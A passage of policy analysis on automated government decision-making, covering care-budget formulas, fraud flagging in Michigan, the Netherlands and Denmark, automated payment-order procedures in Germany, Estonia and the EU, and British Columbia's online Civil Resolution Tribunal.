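In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the court held that Idaho's system for setting care budgets violated due process. The state had built the formula from past records but had discarded about two-thirds of them because they were incomplete or contained errors, so the rest might not represent the people whose budgets the formula set. The court also found that the notices did not properly explain why a budget had fallen and that the appeals process was inadequate. Under a settlement approved in 2017, Idaho agreed to develop a new system.

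The Arkansas software did not carry out the formula its designers intended, while Idaho's formula was based on poor data. Australia had far more data than Idaho, but more data does not prevent a software error like the one in Arkansas. Outsiders could check for such an error if they could reproduce individual results, so the Ombudsman's doubts about whether they can matter for accuracy as well as openness.

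### Formula budgets for disability support

Australia also plans to use formulas to set budgets in its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Planners have traditionally built each person's budget from the supports they considered reasonable and necessary. Under a law passed in 2024, an assessor will instead measure the person's needs, and a set method will turn the assessment into a budget. In 2025 the government chose an interview-based tool called I-CAN for the assessments.

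The change is part of a wider dispute over the scheme's cost. In mid-2026 a Senate committee recommended passing another government NDIS bill, provided the government supplied a reform roadmap and the states delivered the support they had promised outside the scheme. Ability News reports that Labor considers the scheme too big, while the Coalition called the bill undercooked, the Greens wanted it withdrawn and Pocock asked for more scrutiny. Weisenberger (2026) argues in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target* that taking people out of the process will damage participants' lives.

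Disability is probably harder to score than frailty in old age, because the scheme covers children and adults with very different conditions, many of them rare. A formula will have few past cases to draw on for the rarest conditions. Planners still set budgets the old way, so the government can run a test it passed up with aged care. It could calculate a formula budget for a sample of participants without applying it, compare it with the planner's budget, and ask independent clinicians to examine the cases where the two differ most.

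## Flagging fraud by data matching and prediction

Fraud depends on what a person knew and intended, so a parliament cannot make a finding of fraud correct by defining it as whatever a formula gives, as it can with a care budget. Someone who misreports their wages by mistake may have to repay some benefit, but they have not committed fraud.

Northern Express describes a Michigan woman named Martin who worked while claiming unemployment benefit. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment and reported the result as her weekly income. The employer had reported what she actually earned each week, so the figures did not match. The state's software classified the mismatch as fraud. She had collected $2,000 in benefits, and the state demanded $9,000. An official who added up her figures for each two-week pay period would probably have seen that she had simply halved her paychecks.

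### What a flag is worth

Agencies look for fraud with data matching, which compares two records of the same thing, and with statistical prediction. Neither method detects intent. A mismatch can come from a lie, an honest mistake, an employer's error or a mix-up between two people. *The Automated Administrative State* reports that the US government's No Fly List could not distinguish between similar names and caught thousands of people by mistake, including toddlers.

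Prediction also depends on which past cases officials chose to investigate. If they mostly investigated migrants, most of the fraud in their files will be by migrants, and a model trained on those files may flag more migrants for investigation. The files contain little about fraud by people whom nobody suspected.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the agency does with it. An honest claimant has to answer some questions if the flag starts an inquiry, but gets a bill and perhaps a penalty if the agency treats the flag as the decision. Some agencies do something in between, as HMRC did when it stopped Child Benefit payments before asking claimants questions.

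Suppose 1% of an agency's 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and its test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Commit fraud | Do not commit fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| All claimants | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 people flagged, or about 15%, have committed fraud. Write p for the share of claimants who commit fraud (the base rate), s for the share of them the test catches, and f for the share of honest claimants it wrongly flags. Then

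share of flagged people who are guilty = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Catching every fraudster would raise this share only to 17%. Cutting the false flags from 5% of honest claimants to 1% would raise it to 48%. The share also depends on how common fraud is. In a programme where 10% of claimants commit fraud, 67% of the people flagged by the original test would be fraudsters. An agency therefore cannot assume that a test will work as well in a new programme as in the old one.

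The test still finds far more fraud than random selection would. If investigators picked 5,850 claimants at random, they would expect to find about 59 fraudsters, compared with 900 among the same number flagged by the test. So the test can be a very good way to choose which files to open, even though it would be a terrible way to decide who is guilty, because most of the people it flags are innocent.

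An investigation can close much of this gap if it brings in new information. Suppose investigators compare payslips with bank statements, and this check also catches 90% of the guilty and wrongly implicates 5% of the innocent. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it leaves 810 guilty people and about 248 innocent ones, so 77% of those still under suspicion are guilty. The agency would still need more evidence before penalising anyone, because almost a quarter of these people are innocent.

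### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan treated flags as decisions. Its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013 to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", which were fixed rules that the agency had written. When the process was fully automated, it worked like this:

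1. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and what claimants had declared.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post.
3. If the claimant did not reply in time, it recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. If they did reply, certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even if the claimant also said that the mistake was unintentional.
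4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefit and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment with interest. If they did not pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

The court found that MiDAS was not programmed to determine whether a claimant had intended to mislead anyone. The agency had reduced fraud to rules by replacing intent with things software could detect, such as a missing reply or a ticked box.

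Claimants had ordinary reasons for not replying to the agency's questionnaires. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Her former employer said she had quit, which would have made her ineligible, and in May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to say she should check the account. She no longer claimed benefits and sometimes deleted the agency's emails. A year later, the agency ruled that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and the agency sent her questionnaires to her old address.

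The agency had also redesigned the questionnaire, removing a warning that a failure to respond would lead to a finding of fraud. CSG, a consultancy that advised the agency, had recommended clearer wording and had said that MiDAS should only suggest decisions, which an examiner would review. But CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. It also proposed averaging a claimant's earnings when neither the claimant nor the employer supplied credible figures.

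MiDAS averaged wages much as Robodebt later did. It recorded that Khadija Cole had earned exactly $733.45 and been overpaid $362 in each of 13 weeks. The agency demanded $4,706 and a penalty of $18,824. Cole and Mendyk later admitted fraud in agreements with the agency during bankruptcy proceedings, so their cases are better evidence that the procedure was defective than that they were innocent.

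Staff handled parts of many cases, but they used the same logic trees as MiDAS, so an examiner could reach the same finding without considering intent. It was not always clear whether a person or MiDAS had decided a case. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the records showed that MiDAS had moved her cases to "closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

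### The agency's review and the lawsuits

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the cases in which claimants had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final results.

| How the agency had handled the case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
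|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In all, the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered about 22,000 cases decided by computer alone (Associated Press, 2017).

Most people whose findings the agency reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore much better at finding overpayments than the 85% suggests. In other cases, the agency had averaged wages and so assigned them to weeks in which the person had not earned them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in the first 14,454 reviews of cases with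 some staff involvement. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many employers were slow to do. Some of these claimants may have committed fraud that the agency could no longer prove.

The investigators' lower reversal rate suggests that they prevented some mistakes, although the cases they received may also have been stronger. Even so, the agency could not defend 44% of the findings in cases it had sent to investigators.

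Under a settlement in a federal lawsuit, the agency agreed to suspend collection and re-examine the automated findings. It refunded more than $20.8 million after the reviews. Michigan also passed a law against finding fraud solely because a computer had identified a discrepancy. The 400% penalty was a separate problem. Wanda Stokes, the official in charge, told the Associated Press that the agency could not lower it on its own because it was set by law.

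Claimants also wanted compensation. The agency had billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 and, although he protested in time, took his tax refund before resolving his protest. It later accepted that he had been eligible for every payment and had concealed nothing, and returned his money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that he and others could seek damages from the state for violations of due process.

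The state then agreed to pay $20 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency had turned the system off. About 3,200 people shared the money, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). But a federal appeals court ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

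Putting people back in charge did not prevent a backlog. A state audit covering the pandemic found about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The agency had made no payments related to nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, but an honest claimant who waits months for an investigator also goes without benefits. A flag that merely starts an inquiry is fairly harmless only if the agency has enough staff to finish the inquiry or keeps paying in the meantime.

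### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit towards the cost of nurseries and childminders. This is separate from the child benefit that the Social Insurance Bank pays largely by computer. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were falsely accused of fraud, in a scandal that brought down the government. Most had low incomes, and ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected.

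Software was only part of the cause, although Amnesty's title blames algorithms. The minister responsible (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2020) told parliament that parents had suffered from a combination of biased fraud investigations, a lack of humanity in the benefits office, harsh "all or nothing" rules and political pressure to fight fraud.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the software as a risk classification model that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty found that the model used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as one of its categories (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Two parents with equally accurate applications could therefore face different chances of investigation because one was not a Dutch citizen.

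The authority's use of nationality was also a legal problem. It should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014 but still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the Dutch data protection authority called the processing of this data unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Removing nationality from a model doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because other data, such as a postcode, can be a proxy for it.

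The repayment rule determined how much a parent lost after an investigation. In *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the Raad van State, the highest Dutch court for these cases, reviews its own decisions. The law required parents to account for the benefit and pay part of the childcare costs themselves, but did not specify what happened if they could prove only some of the payments. The tax authority decided that a parent who could not prove every payment for the year was entitled to nothing. The court accepted this reading from 2011 until October 2019.

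Suppose childcare costs a family €8,000 a year and the benefit covers €6,000. The parents can prove that they paid €7,810, which leaves €190 unexplained. One could write the authority's rule, and a proportionate alternative, like this:

```
All or nothing:   if proven = cost, benefit = 6,000; otherwise benefit = 0
Proportionate:    benefit = 6,000 × proven / cost
```

The family must repay €6,000 under the first rule and €142.50 under the second. Both rules are completely codified and need the same facts, and a computer or an official could apply either without error. The codifiability claim therefore gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

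The €190 figure comes from a real case in which a parent had to repay thousands of euros. In another case, which Nextens describes, the authority cited a €115 gap to justify its decision on a whole year's benefit, but this time the court ruled for the parent.

The strict rule was easier to defend when the court first approved it. Some early cases involved fraud, or parents who could account for almost none of the money. One family could explain only €1,600 of the €60,000 it had received. The authority also argued that parents would have little reason to pay their own share if the unpaid share was all it recovered. The mistakes in later cases were much smaller, but the authority still demanded everything back. Because it had paid advances for years before checking systematically, a family could receive demands for several years at once, totalling tens of thousands of euros.

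The Raad van State's advisory division had warned that a scheme on this scale needed a hardship clause, which would let officials depart from the rules in harsh cases. The government did not add one, and parliament voted down amendments that would have. Judges later took the missing clause as a reason to read the law strictly. Van Ettekoven, who led the division that decided these appeals, wrote that until 2019 it had treated the law as mandatory, leaving no room for proportionality.

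The district court in Rotterdam was using a proportionate approach years before the higher court, the Raad van State, abandoned its strict line, and wrote to the higher court about it. The judges discussed the letter at a meeting in February 2014, but the Raad van State never answered it. In 2019, the Raad van State changed course and required the authority to weigh the interests involved (Drahmann and Jongkind, 2020). In 2021, it apologised for having kept to the strict line too long.

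Abolishing the risk model would have made the choice of families to investigate less discriminatory, but a family with €190 unaccounted for would still have lost its entire benefit if an official checked its file. If repayments had been proportionate to the error, families would have repaid little for most small mistakes, but the choice of whom to investigate would still have been discriminatory.

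### Predicting who will break the rules

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined data from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, but nobody outside government could check its results. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because it did not make the system transparent and verifiable enough. SyRI only flagged people for further investigation, but the court considered that being flagged significantly affected a person's private life. The claimants did not have to prove that any particular flag was wrong.

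Rotterdam was more open about its model for choosing welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports (2023) contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. The city later handed over the trained model too, so journalists could test how changing a person's data affected their score. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the data included the length of someone's last romantic relationship, how often they had emailed the city, and caseworkers' impressions of their ability to influence others. A caseworker's comment that someone had low self-esteem could raise suspicion. Even with this information, the model did little better than random selection.

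Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that picked out new welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality and gender. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with two partners, reported in 2025 that an early version nevertheless wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The developers then changed how much weight different groups had in the training data, and in tests this reduced the difference.

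In 2023, the city tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, so the city abandoned it. A pilot of this size contains few cases from any one group, so some of the change in bias could be due to chance. Even so, the city had no reason to continue, and it learned this before making the system permanent.

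In Denmark, a model called Really Single flags people who may be hiding a partner. Amnesty International argues that it puts people with unusual households at risk of investigation, such as married couples who live apart because of a disability and families with several generations in one home. Another model prioritizes investigating people with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. AFP's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reports that Hellen Mukiri-Smith, an Amnesty researcher, described the system as "mass surveillance". Showing that the flags are also less accurate for these groups would require the investigation results for each group.

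The Dutch tax authority still has similar problems. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (October 2025) discusses the data protection authority's investigation of the algorithms that the tax authority uses to check returns and for other work. A newspaper reported in a headline that more than 50 of them were illegal. The regulator was more cautious in its letter, questioning whether they complied with the law, and the tax authority thought the headline exaggerated.

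### When flags beat the alternatives

An agency that stops using software still has to decide whom to investigate. It can choose at random, which treats everyone equally but mostly bothers honest people, or it can rely on tip-offs and officials' hunches, which may be as biased as any model and are harder to test. A model that finds the same amount of fraud with fewer investigations would spare many innocent people from being investigated.

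HMRC's 2024 pilot is good evidence that data matching can help identify which families to investigate. More than half of the families HMRC investigated because of their travel records were ineligible for Child Benefit. If the share of all families who are ineligible is close to HMRC's 2% estimate for fraud and error, random checks would have found only about one ineligible family in 50.

HMRC had an easier task than Rotterdam or Amsterdam. It was looking for a specific fact, whether a family had moved abroad, and travel records are direct though imperfect evidence of that. It could also stop the benefit without proving intent. Rotterdam's model had to infer wrongdoing from traits that many honest people share.

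An agency could test whether a model is worth using by investigating a small random sample of claimants alongside those the model flags, without telling investigators which are which. The random sample would show how common fraud is and how much of it the model misses. It would also provide training data that does not depend on whom officials suspected in the past. If caseworkers also chose some of the files, the agency could compare their choices with the model's and with random selection under the same conditions.

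## Court orders issued when nobody replies

Michigan's agency treated a missing reply as proof of fraud. Civil courts also rule against people who don't reply, and some have automated a whole procedure for this. In a payment order procedure, a creditor files a standard form, the court checks that it is complete, and the debtor receives a notice. If the debtor objects, the dispute can go to a judge. If the debtor doesn't reply, the claim becomes an order that a bailiff can enforce. This is a default decision, one made in the claimant's favor because the other side did not respond. British Columbia's online tribunal also makes default decisions.

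Many people who have not paid a phone bill have no argument against it. They forgot it or have no money. A full lawsuit over such a bill would waste a judge's time and usually leave the debtor with higher costs.

### Germany's Mahnverfahren

Germany has had official forms for machine processing of payment orders since 1978, and creditors now start about 80% of cases electronically. Kalamees, Sein and Saare (2025), in *Euroopa Liidu liikmesriikide maksekäsumenetluse regulatsiooni ning Euroopa Kohtu praktika analüüs*, a University of Tartu study, describe how the procedure, called the Mahnverfahren, works:

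1. The creditor enters both sides' names and addresses, the amount, and the type of claim, which they can pick from a catalogue. They do not have to give reasons or evidence.
2. The software checks the form and looks for implausible entries, such as very high interest or collection costs. It can refer these to a court officer, who may also step in at any other stage.
3. If it finds no obstacle, it prints a payment order with the court's stamp, and the court has the order delivered.
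4. The debtor has two weeks to object and need not say why. An objection after that still counts if the court has not yet issued the next order.
5. If there is no objection, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order, which has the force of a default judgment. The debtor has another two weeks to challenge it, but a challenge does not automatically stop a bailiff who has already started.

After an objection, the case moves to an ordinary court if either side has asked for that. The creditor must then give reasons for the claim, and a judge examines it. If neither side has asked, the case goes no further.

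Until the debtor objects, nobody checks whether the debt exists, and the court must tell the debtor this in the payment order. One German court rejected a machine-readable application because the creditor had attached documents, which it said courts have no time to read. Legal commentators think the rejection went too far.

The software issues an order if the form is filled in correctly and no objection has arrived in time. It can apply this exact rule to almost any claim for a fixed sum, however vague the law behind it. A landlord who wants 600 euros for a scratched floor could get an order without anyone considering whether the tenant took reasonable care. The procedure is highly codifiable because it leaves out the part of the case that needs judgement. Leaving that part out works only if the tenant would have objected to a bad claim.

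### Other versions

The European order for payment, available since December 2008, covers uncontested cross-border money claims within the EU. The creditor describes the evidence on a form but need not attach it, and the debtor has 30 days to object. Unlike a German court, the court must reject a clearly unfounded claim, although it has little more than the form to judge from.

Since 2010, Poland has run an electronic procedure in which one court in Lublin handles claims from the whole country. There, too, the creditor lists the evidence without attaching it.

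England has no separate payment order, but a creditor can file an ordinary money claim online. The defendant normally has 14 days to respond, or 28 if they first acknowledge the claim. If the defendant does neither, the creditor can request judgment for the sum claimed, and no judge weighs the evidence. Most county court judgments are made this way.

Centralising and automating this work can save a lot of time. In July 2025, Bulgaria introduced a court module that allocates applications among courts and processes them electronically. *Digital transformation in Justice*, by Information Services, the company that launched the module, reports that orders now take a few hours instead of several months.

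### What the objection rate leaves out

The number of objections is a poor measure of accuracy, as is the number of complaints to Finnish Customs. In the invented figures below, two courts each receive 10,000 claims and, for simplicity, only people who do not owe the money object.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims for money not owed | 500 | 1,000 |
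| Objections | 200 | 200 |
| Orders issued | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Wrong orders | 300 | 800 |
| Share of orders that are wrong | 3.1% | 8.2% |

Both courts have an objection rate of 2%, but Court B makes more than twice as many mistakes. It could discover this by checking a random sample of unanswered claims with the creditors and debtors.

Kalamees and colleagues suggest several reasons why people with a good defence stay silent. They may not know that they can object, or may not realise what happens if they don't. They may be unable to tell whether the claim is right, because the creditor sends so little evidence. Others fear the cost of a court case. Estonia's objection form has a box for reasons, although the law does not require any, so an ordinary reader may think they need a legal argument within 15 days. Kalamees and colleagues recommend a form that asks only for what the law requires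 and more prominently states the consequences of not replying.

These explanations are plausible, but they come from lawyers analysing the procedure, not from a survey of debtors, so they do not show which reason matters most. A court could learn more by randomly assigning debtors to receive either the old form or the simpler one. If the simpler form led to more objections, and judges upheld a good share of them, the old form had been keeping some debtors with valid defences from objecting.

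### Errors that a form check misses

If the notice never arrived, the lack of a reply does not show that the debtor accepts the claim. A creditor may have only the address that a customer gave years ago, and software can check that the form includes an address but not whether the debtor still lives there. In England, a judgment not paid within a month normally stays on a public register for six years, so some people first learn of a claim when a lender refuses them credit.

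Courts can reopen such cases. According to the European e-Justice Portal (2025), a debtor in Estonia can challenge an order if the notice did not reach them in time through no fault of their own, or if the claim is clearly unfounded. But the debtor has to start the challenge, and by then a bailiff may already have taken money from their account.

Old debts are another problem. A creditor who waits too long loses the right to force a debtor to pay, but German courts consider this only if the debtor raises it. The German form need not state when the debt fell due, so the software often could not calculate the time limit even if the law required it. After complaints about expired debts and old addresses, Poland restricted its electronic procedure in 2013 to claims that had fallen due in the previous three years, the usual limit for business claims. It also required creditors to supply an individual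 debtor's national identification number. Software can check both conditions, though it has to rely on the creditor for the due date.

An invented invoice looks the same on the form as a real one. Estonia lets large creditors connect their own computers to the court system, and a regulation from October 2025 allows the system's operator to cut off for three years anyone who files false or incomplete data this way (Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs' *Justiitsministri 5. augusti 2015. a määruse nr 26* (2025)). Losing access is a serious threat to a debt collector that files thousands of claims, but the threat works only if somebody notices the false data. The debtor is the person most likely to notice, and in these cases the debtor has not replied.

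Some debts are real but rest on a contract term that the law does not allow. Suppose a woman pays one loan instalment three days late, and a clause lets the lender demand the remaining 4,000 euros at once. The lender's form correctly states the date of the contract, the yearly cost of the credit and the sum, so the software issues the order. She may never learn that a judge could have struck out the clause.

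Lawmakers have written exact rules for small parts of this problem. Germany bars consumer loans from the procedure if their yearly cost was more than 12 percentage points above the central bank's base rate when the parties signed. With the base rate of 1.27% set in July 2025, the limit is 13.27%. Estonia has similar limits on the cost of credit and on late-payment interest. Software can enforce limits like these, but it would not detect the clause in the woman's contract, because the form does not include it.

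### Banco Español de Crédito and later rulings

Under a 1993 EU directive, unfair terms in consumer contracts do not bind the consumer. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties at the consumer's expense. Applying this standard requires someone to read the contract. In *Banco Español de Crédito, SA v Joaquín Calderón Camino* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a court may do so when the consumer has said nothing.

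Calderón Camino had borrowed 30,000 euros for a car at 7.95% interest, with 29% on late payments. When he fell behind, the bank applied for a payment order for 29,381.95 euros. The Spanish judge found the 29% rate unfair, although nobody had asked for it to be reviewed, and reduced it to 19%. The bank argued that Spanish law did not let a court raise the point on its own initiative in this procedure.

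The Court of Justice held that national law may not prevent a court from examining a term if the court already has the facts and law it needs. The reasoning, as Kalamees and colleagues summarise it, was that a lender could otherwise escape consumer law by applying for a payment order instead of suing. But the Spanish judge had been wrong to choose a new rate. National courts must remove an unfair term and may not rewrite it, according to Lexgo's *ECJ holds that national courts must exclude rather than modify unfair terms*. If courts only rewrote such terms, lenders would risk little by including them.

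The ruling left a large gap, because a court that receives only a form lacks the facts it needs. In 2018, the Court of Justice considered Polish and Slovak procedures in which judges examined the terms only if the consumer objected. It accepted that a right to object can be enough protection, but only if consumers can use it without much difficulty.

| Procedure | Time to object | What the debtor must supply |
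|---|---|---|
| Poland, claims on promissory notes (2018 case) | 2 weeks | Reasons, evidence and three quarters of the court fee |
| Slovakia (2018 case) | 15 days | Reasons |
| Austria | 4 weeks | The same information as in a defence to a lawsuit |
| Estonia | 15 days | No reasons |
| Germany | 2 weeks | No reasons |

The Court found the Polish and Slovak rules too demanding. Kalamees and colleagues conclude that Estonia's rules are also inadequate because the time to reply is so short and the form so confusing. They report that some German lawyers doubt whether the two weeks allowed in Germany are sufficient. The Court has not said how long would be enough.

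In the Bondora cases of 2019, an Estonian lender sought European orders for payment against borrowers in Spain and refused to provide documents, because neither the EU regulation nor Spanish law required any (Conflict of Laws' *Consumers rights strike back*). The EU Court of Justice held that a judge may demand documents, including the contract, to check for unfair terms. In a later Bulgarian case, it added that judges may not skip the check because of a heavy workload.

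If nobody examines the contract terms before the order, a court must be able to do so afterwards. In *Finanmadrid EFC* (2016), a Spanish court official with no power to assess the terms had closed the payment order stage, and the enforcement judge was not allowed to assess them either. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this combination broke EU law. According to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union says bankruptcy court must consider whether*, the Court applied the same reasoning to Polish bankruptcy courts in July 2025.

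Reviewing a court order years later is a poor substitute for checking the claim before the order is issued. *Unfair Contract Terms*, by the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, describes a loan for which a court issued a payment order without analysing the contract. The lender used the order for years, until the Prosecutor General brought an extraordinary appeal.

Spain moved the check to the beginning. A 2015 law, quoted in a judgment on the legal database BAILII, requires the court official to pass any claim based on a consumer contract to a judge before making the order. Benefits agencies use similar gates. This one sorts cases by whether the debtor is a consumer, which is easy to establish. The official can still handle the rest of the procedure.

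The judge's check can be fairly light. In November 2025, the Court of Justice accepted a Spanish rule under which the judge only proposes a lower sum that leaves out amounts based on apparently unfair terms. According to NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* (2025), the judge does not have to hear the consumer or declare the terms void at this stage, and the creditor may sue for the rest later. This is allowed only if the order does not settle the matter for good and the consumer can get a full hearing in later proceedings.

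### Estonia's "robot judge"

On 25 March 2019, Wired reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for small claims. Other outlets repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* added that the system would analyse the documents in disputes worth less than 7,000 euros and issue a decision that the parties could appeal to a human judge.

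The Estonian Ministry of Justice denied this almost three years later in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022). It called the article misleading and wrote that there had been no such project "or even an ambition" for one. The ministry was using machine learning only to transcribe hearings and to remove names from published decisions.

The ministry did plan to automate the payment order. Court officials ran the procedure, but software already tracked the deadlines and produced and sent all the documents, which needed no signature. Some checks, such as those on debtors' addresses, were still partly manual. The payment order system only had to check whether an objection had arrived, whereas a robot judge would have had to read the evidence and decide who was right, as researchers now ask language models to do.

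Since then, Estonia has connected creditors' computers to the system, but judicial assistants still handle the cases and can pass legally difficult ones to a judge. Consumer law is also leading to more human checking. Lenders must assess whether a borrower can afford a loan, and in 2023 Estonia's Supreme Court held that they must prove they have done so even when they apply for a payment order. Courts now ask for the loan contract in some cases, although the procedural code does not require creditors to attach it.

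In 2026, Estonia's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allows a payment order if no court can check the lender's assessment on its own initiative, either before the order or during enforcement. EU Law Radar's *Case C-572/26, Kangi* explains the problem with relying on borrowers to object. They have 15 days to do so, but the court papers contain nothing about the assessment, and a borrower who objects and loses may face much higher costs. The Supreme Court also asked whether it must close the procedure to consumer loans if the right to object is not a sufficient safeguard and judges cannot interpret Estonian law to allow the check. The case is pending.

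Closing it would send a lot of work to judges. Estonian courts received 45,566 payment order cases in 2020, and the county courts had 152 judges in early 2021, according to NJORD Law Firm. If judges had handled all of those cases, each would have had about 300 more a year. The number of cases had fallen to 31,120 by 2025, according to Luha's *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025*. Not all of them concern consumer loans. A Spanish-style check would take less of a judge's time than a lawsuit, but lenders would have to file the contract and the affordability assessment with every claim.

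## What British Columbia's online tribunal automates

People make all the binding decisions at the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, although more than 99% of its users access it online. The tribunal opened in July 2016 and decides the kind of small dispute that Estonia's robot judge was supposed to take over. It hears small claims of up to C$5,000, disputes of any size about strata property (condominiums), and some claims about road accidents, societies, cooperatives and intimate images.

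### Who decides at each step

Users begin with the Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous tool that asks questions and gives legal information based on the answers. According to *What is the Solution Explorer?*, by the Canadian Bar Association's British Columbia branch (CBABC), knowledge engineers asked volunteer lawyers about the most common problems in their fields. The tribunal's team turned the lawyers' answers into large maps of questions and advice, which tribunal members checked for errors and omissions. The tool is rule-based automation, because people wrote every question and piece of advice. CBABC calls it a basic form of artificial intelligence, while The Legal Education Foundation says it involves none.

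The Legal Education Foundation describes a trial run with the user playing a seller whose customer has not paid. The tool gave the seller a warning about the time limit for claims, an explanation that a buyer might be owed a refund for faulty goods, and a draft letter demanding payment. One of its questions was "Has the buyer started bankruptcy proceedings", which a seller could take to mean proceedings against the seller. A user who misreads a question may get advice meant for a different problem, and no staff see the answers until the user applies to the tribunal.

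The Solution Explorer cannot reject a claim, so its mistakes usually do less harm than a wrong benefit decision. But a person with a good claim might misunderstand the advice and give up, and the tribunal would never know. The tribunal collects ratings from users and revises the tool every three months, but people given bad advice may not realise it. A better check would be to have ordinary people enter invented disputes and lawyers judge whether the resulting advice was right.

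If the user decides to make a claim, the tool selects the right form. Staff then check whether the claim is within the tribunal's powers. British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* (2012) also requires the claim to be reasonable on its face. An applicant whose claim seems to fall outside the tribunal's powers can withdraw it for a refund or ask a tribunal member to decide whether it does.

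| Step | What the software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Solution Explorer | Gives information and drafts letters | The user, who chooses whether to claim |
| Application | Collects the details of the claim | Staff, or a tribunal member if the applicant disagrees with them |
| Negotiation | Carries messages between the two sides | The two sides |
| Facilitation | Gives access to the case online | The two sides, with a case manager's help |
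| Decision | Collects evidence and arguments | A tribunal member |

A tribunal member can turn a settlement into an order that courts will enforce. If the two sides do not settle, a member reads their evidence and writes a decision, sometimes after a video hearing. Intimate-image claims skip negotiation, and a case manager helps the applicant prepare evidence from the start.

A tribunal member also makes the default decision when a respondent does not reply, whereas the German payment order procedure can leave this to software. But the tribunal generally assumes that a respondent who does not reply is liable, so the member may decide without testing the claim.

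### What ten years of figures show

Civil Resolution Tribunal's *About the CRT* gives totals for 13 July 2016 to 31 March 2026.

| | Number | Share of closed disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Solution Explorer sessions | 334,702 | |
| Applications | 59,740 | |
| Disputes closed | 50,332 | 100% |
| Withdrawn or resolved by consent | 22,687 | 45% |
| Final decisions by a member | 11,957 | 24% |
| Default decisions | 11,357 | 23% |

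Most of the remaining 9% or so were probably claims that the tribunal refused to accept or to resolve.

There were more than five Solution Explorer sessions for every application. In 2024–25 the ratio was about four to one, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* suggests is because many people resolved their disputes on their own. Some probably did, but one user may go through the questions several times, and others may be curious, go to court instead or give up. Because the tool is anonymous, the tribunal cannot tell these groups apart, though it could invite users to leave an email address for a follow-up question.

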